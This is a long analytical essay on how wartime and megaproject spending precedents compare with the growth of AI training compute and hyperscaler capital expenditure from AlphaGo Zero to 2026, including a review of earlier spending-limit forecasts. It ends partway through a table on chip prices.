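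The Manhattan Project's closest counterpart to AI training compute is the supply of bomb fuel. Once a method works, more plants make more enriched uranium, just as more chips perform more operations. The thousandfold gain in explosive power came from the discovery of fission, which the project's budget did not fund. The counterpart in AI would be a discovery that made each operation far more useful.

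## The Second World War: what a wartime share of GDP means

US spending on the Second World War peaked at 43 percent of GDP in 1944, roughly a hundred times the Manhattan Project's share. No American government has spent a larger share of GDP on one purpose, so the figure is a natural upper limit for estimates of what a state could spend on AI. But a training run needs mainly one product, while the war effort bought thousands of different ones.

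### From 2 percent of GDP to 43

Defense spending comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment*, and the shares use the same agency's *Gross Domestic Product*:

| Year | Defense spending | Change on previous year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | $1.7 billion | 1.1× | 1.8% |
| 1940 | $2.8 billion | 1.7× | 2.7% |
| 1941 | $15.4 billion | 5.5× | 11.9% |
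| 1942 | $53.5 billion | 3.5× | 32.2% |
| 1943 | $86.8 billion | 1.6× | 42.7% |
| 1944 | $97.3 billion | 1.1× | 43.3% |
| 1945 | $84.8 billion | 0.9× | 37.2% |

Defense spending grew fastest in 1941, when the United States was at peace until December 7. Congress had begun approving large sums after Germany invaded France in May 1940, and in March 1941 it agreed to supply Britain at American expense. The threat of war raised defense spending to 12 percent of GDP, and it reached 43 percent only after the country entered the war. The Korean War, a limited war, nearly doubled defense spending in 1951 and brought it to 16 percent of GDP in 1952.

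Spending rose 31-fold between 1940 and 1943, so the largest mobilization in American history was proportionally slower than the recent growth in the cost of training frontier AI models. This is mostly because of the starting point: a budget that starts at 2.7 percent of GDP would exceed that year's entire GDP if it grew 40-fold.

Britain raised military spending faster than the United States because it was in greater danger. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) puts British military spending at 15 percent of national expenditure in 1939 and 44 percent in 1940, a rise of 29 percentage points. The largest American rise in one year was 20 points. The British share peaked at 55 percent in 1943.

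Much of the money went to paying and feeding people. The American armed forces grew from 1.6 million in 1941 to 11.4 million in 1944. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross government fixed investment* counts $38 billion of the 1943 defense total, or 19 percent of GDP, as long-lived assets such as ships, aircraft and bases. The Budget for Fiscal Year 2003's *Major Public Physical Capital Investment Outlays in Percentage Terms* gives 30 percent for fiscal 1943, presumably because it uses a broader definition. A project that would spend most of its money on equipment is better compared with either of these figures than with the full 43 percent.

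### How the money became aircraft

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year. American factories had built fewer than 4,000 in 1938, including civilian ones. The Army Air Forces' statistics in *Aircraft and Equipment* record how many military planes the factories delivered:

| Year | Military aircraft | Change on previous year | Heavy and very heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
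| 1940 | 6,028 | | 61 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2× | 319 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5× | 2,618 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8× | 9,616 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1× | 16,334 |

The number of planes rose 16-fold in four years. Their total weight rose more than 40-fold, because the factories moved from trainers to bombers.

A dispute over contracts caused the first delay. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, reports that Congress cut the permitted profit on aircraft from 12 to 8 percent in June 1940, and the manufacturers refused to sign. They also wanted to write off new factories against tax over five years instead of sixteen or more, in case the emergency ended and left them with plants nobody needed. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33, and in October Congress gave way.

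Building took much longer. A new assembly plant took 31 months on average to reach full operation, including 18 months before it produced its first acceptable plane. Enlarging a working plant took about 21 months. None of the combat-plane factories authorized since June 1940 had produced a plane when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and none reached full production before 1943. The planes of 1941 and 1942 came largely from older plants that companies had already enlarged, partly with British and French money. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* estimates that these foreign orders brought peak production forward by as much as a year.

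Ford's huge bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, shows how long a large commitment could take to produce results. The government planned it in the winter of 1940–41, and it delivered 24 complete bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. In September 1943 progress was so poor that air force officials suggested the government take over the plant's management.

The car industry was the obvious place to find more capacity, but for a year and a half car companies mostly declined to help. Sales were booming, and no company would give up its customers unless its rivals did the same. The companies claimed that only 10 or 15 percent of their machine tools could make munitions. The War Production Board stopped all production of passenger cars and light trucks after January 31, 1942, and by June about 66 percent of the industry's machine tools were being used for war work. Car companies eventually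 built well over half of the aircraft engines. Even so, converting a car-engine factory took about 23 months, roughly as long as building a new aircraft-engine factory, because the special machinery took as long to make as the building itself.

As the new factories opened, shortages of materials began to limit production. The Board's priority ratings did not limit the number of urgent orders, and by 1942 these orders required more metal than was available. In 1943 the Board began dividing the expected output of steel, copper and aluminum among the Army, the Navy and other agencies. The agencies then divided their shares among their contractors, who could not build without an allotment even if they had the money.

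Planes became cheaper to make as output grew. Boeing needed more than 140,000 hours of labor to assemble a B-17 bomber in 1941 and fewer than 20,000 in 1944. Its Seattle plant's cumulative output, counted from 1940, grew about 40-fold over that period, so the labor per plane fell by roughly 30 percent with each doubling, although some of the work may have moved to subcontractors. The cost of aircraft fell much less, by about a third on average over the war.

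### Who paid, and what gave way

Private companies and banks would not risk much money on factories that might be worthless after the war, so the government paid 89 percent of the $3.8 billion invested in aircraft plants. It usually built a plant through a public body, the Defense Plant Corporation, and leased it to a manufacturer.

Taxes covered a little over 40 percent of federal spending during the war. Congress extended the income tax from about 4 million people in 1939 to more than 40 million by 1945, and employers began withholding it from wages in 1943. Federal revenue rose from about 7 percent of GDP to 21 percent. The Treasury borrowed the rest by selling bonds to households, companies and banks, while the Federal Reserve held interest rates down. The deficit reached about 30 percent of GDP in fiscal 1943.

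War workers now had more money and fewer things to buy, which would normally have driven prices up. The government froze most retail prices in April 1942 and rationed scarce goods such as gasoline, sugar and meat, so households needed coupons as well as cash to buy them. Families saved much of the money they could not spend, a good deal of it in war bonds.

In January 1942, government economists estimated how much other spending would have to fall to make room for a defense budget of $56 billion in 1943. College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part Three* reports their estimates as cuts of 70 percent in spending on durable consumer goods and 80 percent in business investment, but only 4 percent in basic consumer goods. Actual defense spending in 1943 was more than 50 percent above that budget.

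The economy could bear this because it was growing so fast. Output rose 92 percent after inflation between 1939 and 1944, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product*. With defense spending adjusted by the same price index, the increase in total output from 1939 to 1943 was slightly larger than the increase in defense spending. Non-defense output peaked in 1941 and fell by about a tenth over the next two years. The true fall was probably somewhat larger, since price controls hid part of the inflation. Americans gave up new cars and new houses for a few years, but most of the 43 percent of GDP spent on the war came from growth since 1939.

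### Car plants and chip plants

Some of that growth came from putting idle people to work. According to the historian Tassava, about 5.3 million Americans were still unemployed in the summer of 1940. Unemployment is far lower today, so a surge on the wartime scale would have to take workers from other jobs almost from the start. This matters less for chips than it did for aircraft, because a chip factory employs few people relative to the value of its output. It would be a bigger problem in the construction of data centers and power plants, which requires electricians and other skilled workers who already have jobs.

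The lack of convertible factories is a more serious problem. Before the war, the United States made aircraft worth only about 3.5 percent as much as its cars, so the aircraft industry could draw on the engineers, tools and suppliers of an industry nearly thirty times its size. AI chipmakers have no similar industry to draw on. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. The chips also need a special kind of memory, and two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all of it. Factories that make chips for cars or appliances cannot take over any of this work without new machines.

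The nearest equivalent to the car plants is TSMC's production of phone and laptop processors, which uses the same advanced lines as AI chips. A government could try to get TSMC to switch those lines to AI chips, much as the War Production Board stopped car production. But if AI chips already fill half of the lines, converting the rest would only double AI chip output, and memory might run short before that. Any larger increase needs new factories. TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024. The average aircraft plant of the 1940s was in full operation after two and a half years.

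Before Pearl Harbor, the American public accepted large defense budgets, but the government hesitated to interfere much with civilian life, and car production rose in 1941. Closing the car lines became politically possible only after the country entered the war. A peacetime AI project would probably have to work as the government did in 1941, with plenty of money but little power to take chips from other buyers.

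### War over Taiwan

The most likely route to wartime powers is a war with China, which would probably begin over Taiwan. An American project could therefore get almost unlimited money just as it became impossible to buy chips.

In the 1940s, the War Department wanted new factories at least 200 miles inside the country's borders, even though American factories were out of the enemy's reach. Taiwan's chip plants stand about 100 miles from the Chinese coast, on an island that imports nearly all of its energy. A Chinese blockade could stop production by cutting off the plants' fuel, chemicals and spare parts, without any need to capture or bomb them. Harrison finds that blockade and lost imports held back mobilization in Italy and Japan more than any failure of will or planning did. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would face the same problem with its chip imports.

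It would still have the chips already in its data centers. A government could use emergency powers to put many of them under one project, which might allow a larger training run within months. But that jump would come from pooling existing chips and could happen only once. Spending could add few chips until plants outside Taiwan had grown, and money committed after the war began might take three years or more to produce any.

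This obstacle may not arise, because a government might start a surge out of fear of a rival's AI program, without any fighting. It could also fade, since each new plant in Arizona reduces the dependence on Taiwan. The surge of 1940 and 1941 is the more useful precedent because the United States placed its largest early orders while its supply lines were still open.

### Forty-three percent or six

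Wartime shares are a plausible upper bound, since several countries reached them. Britain kept military spending above half of its national expenditure for four years without a major breakdown in food or power supplies. The United States stayed above 40 percent for two years while its economy grew. Germany and Japan reached about three quarters in 1944, shortly before both economies collapsed, though bombing, blockade and invasion contributed heavily to the collapse. There is little reason to think a modern economy could bear less. Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, attributes most of the variation in how far countries mobilized to their level of economic development, and the United States is far richer now than it was then.

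But no single product took a share close to these. American factories built roughly $46 billion worth of aircraft during the war, or 13 to 14 percent of all defense spending from 1940 to 1945. If spending on aircraft rose and fell with the total, it peaked at about 6 percent of GDP. Aircraft production was one of the largest production programs of the war, and it covered everything from two-seat trainers to four-engine bombers.

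The country could have spent more than 6 percent of GDP on aircraft. By 1944 the military had more factory capacity than it needed and was cutting its orders. An AI developer might never have more compute than it needs, since more compute has so far kept improving models. But supply would limit its chip purchases much sooner. Aircraft spending took four years to reach 6 percent of GDP, even with the car industry's help and a head start from foreign orders. If an AI project spent the same share in its first year, while chip output was nearly fixed, it could get more chips only by outbidding other customers, and much of the money would go into higher prices.

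## AlphaGo Zero and the early forecasts of a spending limit

In October 2017 DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, published AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself the board game Go. It used far more compute than nearly every earlier AI system. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year over the previous five years. Several researchers then asked how long anyone could keep paying for such growth, and some used the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program to set upper limits on spending. They made their forecasts between 2018 and 2022, using the prices and budgets of those years, and events have since tested most of the forecasts.

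### A 300,000-fold rise in five years

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in May 2018, measured the growth in training compute since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that drew many researchers to deep learning. AlexNet's developers trained it for five to six days on two consumer graphics chips. OpenAI assumed that the chips ran at a third of their top speed, which gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 300,000 times as much.

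OpenAI first described this growth as a doubling every 3.5 months and later changed the figure to 3.4. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the earlier figure. If compute had doubled every 18 months, as in one version of Moore's law, it would have risen only 12-fold. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014 most large results used one to eight chips, and from 2014 to 2016 they used 10 to 100.

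AlphaGo Zero was well above even this steep trend. It used 24 times as much compute as the next-largest run for which OpenAI shows its calculations, a Google translation system at 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The figure for the translation system includes a rough 32-fold adjustment for the extra data in the commercial version. Without that adjustment, the second-largest run would be a Google project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, and AlphaGo Zero would be 60 to 85 times larger than that.

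Comparing AlphaGo Zero with the trend line gives a similar result. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) puts the line at about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in May 2020, when GPT-3 came out. Extended backward at the same rate, the line is at roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero was therefore about 50 times above the trend, or 1.6 years ahead at the pace of the time. The record then hardly moved. GPT-3 appeared 31 months later and used only twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which was less than a fifth of the trend value.

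Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Zero and a closely related program, AlphaGo Master, out of its preferred fit for frontier compute. It considers them unusual because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Including them also makes growth look faster before them and slower afterward. Frontier compute has grown 3.3× a year since 2018 with both programs included and 4.2× without them, which is slower than before in either case.

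### What DeepMind paid, and why

The best public estimate of AlphaGo Zero's cost comes from Carey, who used it as the starting point for a 2018 forecast. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had said that the program trained on hardware worth up to $35 million, and that other DeepMind projects used the same hardware. Renting Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for the final run would also have cost $35 million at the public price of $6.50 an hour. Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of the public price, which gives about $3 million for the final run and up to $10 million with the earlier experiments.

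A later price supports this estimate. Lohn and Musser calculated that $450 of TPU time in 2021 bought 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at full speed. AlphaGo Zero's compute would have cost $840,000 at that price, or about $2.5 million if the chips ran at a third of full speed.

The same price helps settle a conflict over how much compute was used to train the program. Epoch AI's *Compute trend post 2010* lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/250 of the usual figure. If that were the total, AlphaGo Zero would not be an outlier, but it would also have cost only about $10,000 to train. That is hard to reconcile with $35 million of hardware, so the lower figure is probably an error or counts only part of the work.

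Even $10 million was a small sum for DeepMind's parent, about 0.06 percent of the $16.6 billion that Google spent on research and development in 2017. Go was unusual because a program could make good use of so much computing. AlphaGo Zero produced its own training data by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who had won. It played 4.9 million games, and about halfway through it overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A person playing one-hour games without a break would need about 285 years to get that far. Many chips could also play separate games at the same time.

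Money alone would probably not have been enough to produce AlphaGo Zero in 2014. According to OpenAI, researchers then got diminishing returns from spreading one training run over more chips, and the methods that relaxed this limit arrived in 2016 and 2017. A laboratory with a rich parent company could then use those methods on a scale that few others could afford. Part of the expense came from being early. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, reached the same level a year later with an eighth of the compute.

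The jump did little for general-purpose models at first because AlphaGo Zero had learned only to play Go. A language model in 2017 had no equivalent of the rules of Go for judging its own text, so it had to learn from human writing. In June 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a training run of less than 10¹⁹ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero used about 20,000 times as much four months later. DeepMind or Google could have paid for a far larger transformer, but there was little evidence yet that it would be worth the money. OpenAI did not publish equations relating a language model's size to the compute it needs until 2020. Epoch AI finds that language models caught up with the largest AI systems in training compute around the middle of that year.

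### Carey's calculation

Carey published his forecast in July 2018, two months after OpenAI's analysis. He needed a growth rate, a starting cost and a spending ceiling to estimate when the largest experiment would cost more than anyone could pay.

Compute that doubles every 3.5 months rises tenfold every 0.97 years. Meanwhile, the price of computing was falling by a factor of ten every 4 years on the long-run trend, or every 12 years on the recent one. Carey combined the two rates and concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He used AlphaGo Zero's cost of $10 million as the starting point.

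For companies he set the ceiling at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. For the US government he used $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, which he took to be the Manhattan Project's share. The time left is then the number of tenfold rises between $10 million and the ceiling, multiplied by the years that each one takes:

**years left = log₁₀(ceiling ÷ $10 million) × years per tenfold rise in cost**

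| Backer, as of 2018 | Ceiling | Rise from $10 million | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology company | $20 billion | 2,000× | 3.7–4.6 |
| US government | $200 billion | 20,000× | 4.9–6.0 |
| US government, if special chips made computing 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | 20,000× | 8.2–10.2 |

Carey therefore expected the trend to end within 3.5 to 10 years, between early 2022 and 2028. He called these upper limits, since growth could stop earlier if AI research proved less useful than people hoped. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to last another five years. Carey thought this forecast was bold because he expected companies to have dropped out by then.

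Carey makes a small error in the footnotes, treating 0.97 as the number of tenfold rises in compute per year when it is the number of years per tenfold rise. With this corrected, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and reach the company limit after 3.5 to 4.2 years, instead of 3.7 to 4.6.

Errors in the ceiling matter just as little. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, according to Berg and Ho, so a ceiling based on it should have been $80 billion. At the growth rate Carey assumed, this correction means the government would reach its limit only about half a year earlier. The forecast depends almost entirely on whether costs continue to grow tenfold every year or so.

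This was already in doubt in March 2019, when the commentary *On AI and Compute* calculated that the trend implied a project costing roughly $700 million by late that year. The commentary also warned that AI developers might already have departed from the trend, since nobody had good data on runs after AlphaGo Zero.

### Two later forecasts

Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, repeated the exercise in January 2022. They assumed at first that TPU prices would stay constant, extended OpenAI's trend, and recorded when the largest run would cost more than various famous projects:

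| Cost of the largest run if the 2012–2018 trend had continued | Date |
|---|---|
| Over $450 million | End of 2021 |
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| One year of Apollo (given as $450 billion) | October 2024 |
| US GDP | June 2026 |

Their Apollo figure assumes 2.2 percent of GDP, nearly three times NASA's peak share, but correcting it changes the date by only about five months. Falling prices wouldn't delay the date much either. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the largest run would cost as much as US GDP in May 2027, less than a year later.

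Lohn and Musser also estimated that 35 million AI chips were going into data centers each year, which was probably an overestimate. Even so, by December 2025 a training run on the trend line would have needed all the world's data-center AI chips for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might have broken already, since GPT-3 was below the line. After that, they expected AI progress to depend less on larger runs and more on better algorithms and specialized applications.

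In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used a spending forecast in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* to estimate when developers could afford enough compute to train an AI that would transform the economy. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, which meant that spending would double every six months until then. Hadshar reproduces this reasoning in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

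For 2040, she considered what a company could raise if it believed it was close to building such an AI. The largest technology companies each held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash, and she thought one of them might borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected a whole project to cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run. She therefore forecast spending of $100 billion on a single run in 2040, with spending doubling roughly every two years from 2025. Growth would continue until a run cost 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP, a cap she based on the Manhattan Project and Apollo. On her figures, spending would reach it in the 2040s.

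### What happened

The tenfold trend ended while spending was still far below the forecast limits. Epoch AI dates the slowdown in frontier compute to around 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019, and compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since then. The largest experiments at the time cost about $10 million, about 1/2,000 of Carey's limit for companies. If costs had risen as Carey assumed, the largest run would have cost between $23 billion and $140 billion by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million.

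Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers had been catching up with hardware that already existed. Before 2018 most experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so a team could make its training run ten times larger by using more of its employer's chips. Runs larger than about 10²² FLOP needed big dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to get. AlphaGo Zero had already used about 16 times that much compute.

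The companies' budgets grew far beyond what Carey had allowed for. The five largest US technology companies spent about $380 billion on equipment, buildings and other capital expenditure in 2025, an average of $76 billion each. This money paid for many training runs and for serving customers, so it doesn't exceed the $20 billion limit, which applies to one experiment. But the limit came from a company's annual research budget, and by 2025 these companies' capital expenditure was several times that amount.

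Lohn and Musser were right that the old trend could not last, but they wrongly expected larger runs to matter less. GPT-4 appeared 14 months after their report and used almost 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. They had themselves estimated that a hypothetical GPT-4, about twice as large as the real one, would cost around $200 million, which several companies could easily afford.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges that Cotra was close on willingness to spend and that her main mistake was on algorithms, which improved far faster than she had assumed. That is fair for the period up to 2025. The most expensive known run cost around $400 million, about ten times as much as GPT-4's, so her forecast of $1 billion was too high by a factor of 2.5. Her forecast of slower growth afterward looks less likely to hold. She expected spending to double every two years, or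 grow 1.4× a year, but the cost of frontier runs has recently been growing about 3.5× a year.

### Predicting what a backer will pay

Cotra came closer than superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, who had two more years of evidence. A 2022 tournament asked them how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by the end of 2024. Their median answer was $35 million, which GPT-4's training cost had exceeded by March 2023. According to Hadshar, many of them had estimated current costs and multiplied them by a modest factor.

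AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero probably contributed to this mistake. One team argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for years, noting that AlphaZero and PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model, had cost about the same. The early, unusually expensive AlphaGo programs had hidden several years of growth in the cost of ordinary models. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) had the same problem. Its trend for large systems, which included the AlphaGo programs, projected a training run costing only $80 million by 2030. The author distrusted that result and separately guessed $380 million for 2025, which was very close.

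Another team in the tournament cited Carey's calculation as a reason to expect low spending. But a spending limit implies only that tenfold growth must stop. Spending could triple every year from $10 million for almost seven years before reaching even the $20 billion limit for companies.

It is more useful to ask, as Cotra did, how much money backers could raise and what they would expect to get for it. A company's research budget in 2017 reflected what AI seemed to be worth at the time. When the technology became more valuable, companies put more of their revenue into it and investors offered them more money. This raised their spending limit by an amount that no one could have calculated from the old budgets.

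The same caution applies to the 1 percent of GDP that both Carey and Cotra assumed for a government. Past projects suggest that the United States could pay that much, but its willingness to do so would depend on how much it feared a rival or wanted the result. The most expensive known training run so far has cost about one five-hundredth of Carey's $200 billion.

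## The investment wave after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next four years, the five US hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centers, raised their yearly capital expenditure about fivefold. They spent more in one quarter of 2026 than in all of 2022. If spending surges cause sudden jumps in the compute used for the largest training runs, a jump should appear in this period.

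### From $155 billion to almost $800 billion

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) takes the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from their annual reports to US regulators. The table uses the paper's figures up to 2025 and its estimate for 2027. The 2026 figure adds Oracle's forecast of $65 billion to the other four companies' October guidance.

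| Year | Capex of the five companies | Change on previous year | As a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | | 0.6% |
| 2023 | $150 billion | 1.0× | 0.5% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 1.5× | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.7× | 1.2% |
| 2026 (guidance) | about $795 billion | 2.1× | 2.5% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 1.4× | 3.4% |

In October, the four companies other than Oracle forecast spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in total, up from the little over $640 billion they forecast in January, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon alone forecast about $220 billion. The four spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

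Some of the planned spending may slip into 2027. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that Alphabet, which spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, would need to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth to keep to its plan. Meta spent $35 billion in the third quarter and would need to spend at least $49 billion in the fourth. Microsoft had already cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering computing capacity.

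Capex growth in 2026 is probably closer to 60 or 70 percent than to the 110 percent in the table. Microsoft's figure for 2025 covers a fiscal year that ended that June, so it misses six months of fast growth. The companies also differ on whether they count finance leases, long rentals that work much like purchases. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* counts them for all five companies and puts 2025 capex at nearly $500 billion. On that measure, capex has grown 70 percent a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and at that rate it would reach $770 billion in 2026.

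The shares of GDP are rough too, because they are worldwide spending divided by American GDP. They also leave out about $38 billion spent in 2025 by xAI and several smaller companies that rent out AI chips. They still show the scale of the spending when compared with past spending surges. American telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s, and the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent.

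No company has given a formal figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Wachter and Wachter based their estimate on signed contracts, leases that have yet to begin and the companies' statements about demand. Their estimate implies $985 billion for the four companies other than Oracle, and Fitzgerald also thinks a trillion dollars is likely. The two forecasts use much the same statements, so their agreement adds little evidence. Alphabet's contracts are better evidence that spending will stay high, since at the end of September it had committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

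### How much of it is for AI

The companies' capex totals also include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud servers. Total capex was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023. If none of that went to AI, and non-AI spending has stayed at that level since, AI accounted for about 60 percent of the total in 2025 and 80 percent in 2026.

Both assumptions are doubtful, and the errors go in opposite directions. Some of the spending in 2022 was already for AI. But Amazon's cloud division accounted for only about two thirds of the company's capex in the third quarter of 2026. The rest, almost $28 billion, was more than Amazon's total capex in an average quarter of 2022. Alphabet, by contrast, put the vast majority of its capex into technical infrastructure for AI. Three quarters, or about $600 billion, is a reasonable guess for AI's share of the five companies' capex in 2026.

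Spending by other buyers makes the worldwide total higher. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecast that all spending on AI chips and data centers would approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1 percent of world economic output.

### A jump in chip sales, but not in the largest runs

Nvidia's chip sales jumped in 2023 after staying almost flat in 2022, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing speed). Epoch AI estimates sales of about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2022 and 77,000 in the fourth, though its data for that year are patchy. In the last quarter of 2023, Nvidia sold more than 420,000 H100s.

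Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter by all the major designers grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further within the second period, but Epoch AI finds that slowdown too small to distinguish from chance. It may also be only a lull before Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, enter the sales figures. If 2.5-fold growth is normal, a year of sixfold growth put the computing power sold at 2.4 times the trend, or about one year ahead of it.

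The largest training runs had no such jump. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 had 28 months earlier, while fivefold growth a year would have given a 42-fold rise. Both compute estimates are uncertain, so Grok 4 may have been on the trend, but it was almost certainly not far above it. The surge of 2023 should have had time to affect Grok 4, because buyers usually install chips within a quarter or two of the sale, and Grok 4's training came long after the surge.

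Grok 4 is still the largest training run in Epoch AI's public records, but developers have disclosed little about their models since early 2025, so the records could easily be missing a larger one. The available hardware gives a better idea of what was possible. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Running all of it for 100 days at 40 percent utilization would perform about 10²⁸ FLOP with 8-bit arithmetic, or half as much with 16-bit. The fivefold trend reaches 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026 if extended from Grok 4, or 8.5 × 10²⁷ if extended from GPT-4. A developer with sole use of Colossus 2 would therefore be roughly on the trend.

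One reason for the difference is that capex has grown more slowly than the cost of frontier training. Between 2023 and 2026 the hyperscalers' capex rose about fivefold, while training costs would have risen 43-fold if they grew 3.5-fold a year. Frontier runs could grow faster than the industry because they started so small. GPT-4's $800 million of hardware equaled about half a percent of the hyperscalers' 2022 capex.

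### Where the money went

Training Grok 4, the largest known run, would have taken about 73,000 H100s for 100 days with 8-bit arithmetic, or twice as many with 16-bit, again assuming 40 percent utilization. Epoch AI's sales data add up to about 12 million H100-equivalents between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2025, so the run used around 1 percent of the chips sold in that period.

Much of the capex went to things other than AI chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent 35 percent of its technical investment on data centers and the rest on servers and networking equipment, much of which is not AI chips. Companies also have to build data centers and connect them to power before installing chips, so some of the spending in 2026 is for computing power that will arrive later. Buyers worldwide spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, counting Google's and Amazon's own chips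 at what they cost to make. The five hyperscalers hold around 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. If they bought the same share of that year's chips, they spent roughly $140 billion on them, less than a third of their almost $500 billion in capex, including leases.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half. The rest served smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and AI systems other than language models, such as image generators and the programs that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

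The leading laboratories also needed computing power to serve their customers. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but only about half of it was available for research and training in 2025. The trend of fivefold growth a year would have required a 25-fold increase in the compute used for the largest training run over two years. Even the best-supplied laboratory could therefore keep to the trend only by giving each run a larger share of its chips or running it for longer.

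OpenAI chose to do neither. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the beginning of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them. It would probably have occupied about half of the company's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments. Developers could also now train an existing model further to reason through problems step by step, which for a while gave similar gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute for its initial training than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

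Experiments took up much of the rest. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to them, and only a minority to the final training runs of released models. This is reasonable, because small experiments can show whether a method works before a developer ties up a large part of its chips for months. Andrew Lohn, a co-author of one of the 2022 forecasts, thought Grok 4 was the result of running too few experiments, and described xAI as having used brute force.

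More developers were also competing for the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. At the end of 2025 the five leading laboratories together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI, the largest, had 28 percent. The investment wave increased the number of very large training runs more than the size of the largest. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in the public records, xAI's Grok 3, appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI extrapolates that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. To jump ahead, a laboratory would have had to outbid rivals whose spending was also growing several-fold each year.

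### What higher prices absorbed

When many buyers increase their budgets at once, part of the money goes into higher prices. If spending rises by a factor *s* and prices by a factor *p*, the quantity that buyers get rises by:

**growth in quantity = s ÷ p**

Tripled spending buys twice as much if prices rise by half, and no more than before if prices triple. For AI the relevant price is that of a unit of computing speed, so *p* falls when chips give better performance per dollar. The next table applies the formula to the quarterly chip sales recorded by Epoch AI, in constant dollars:

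| Year ending in | Growth in spending on AI chips | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 5.9× | 1.03× | 6.1× |
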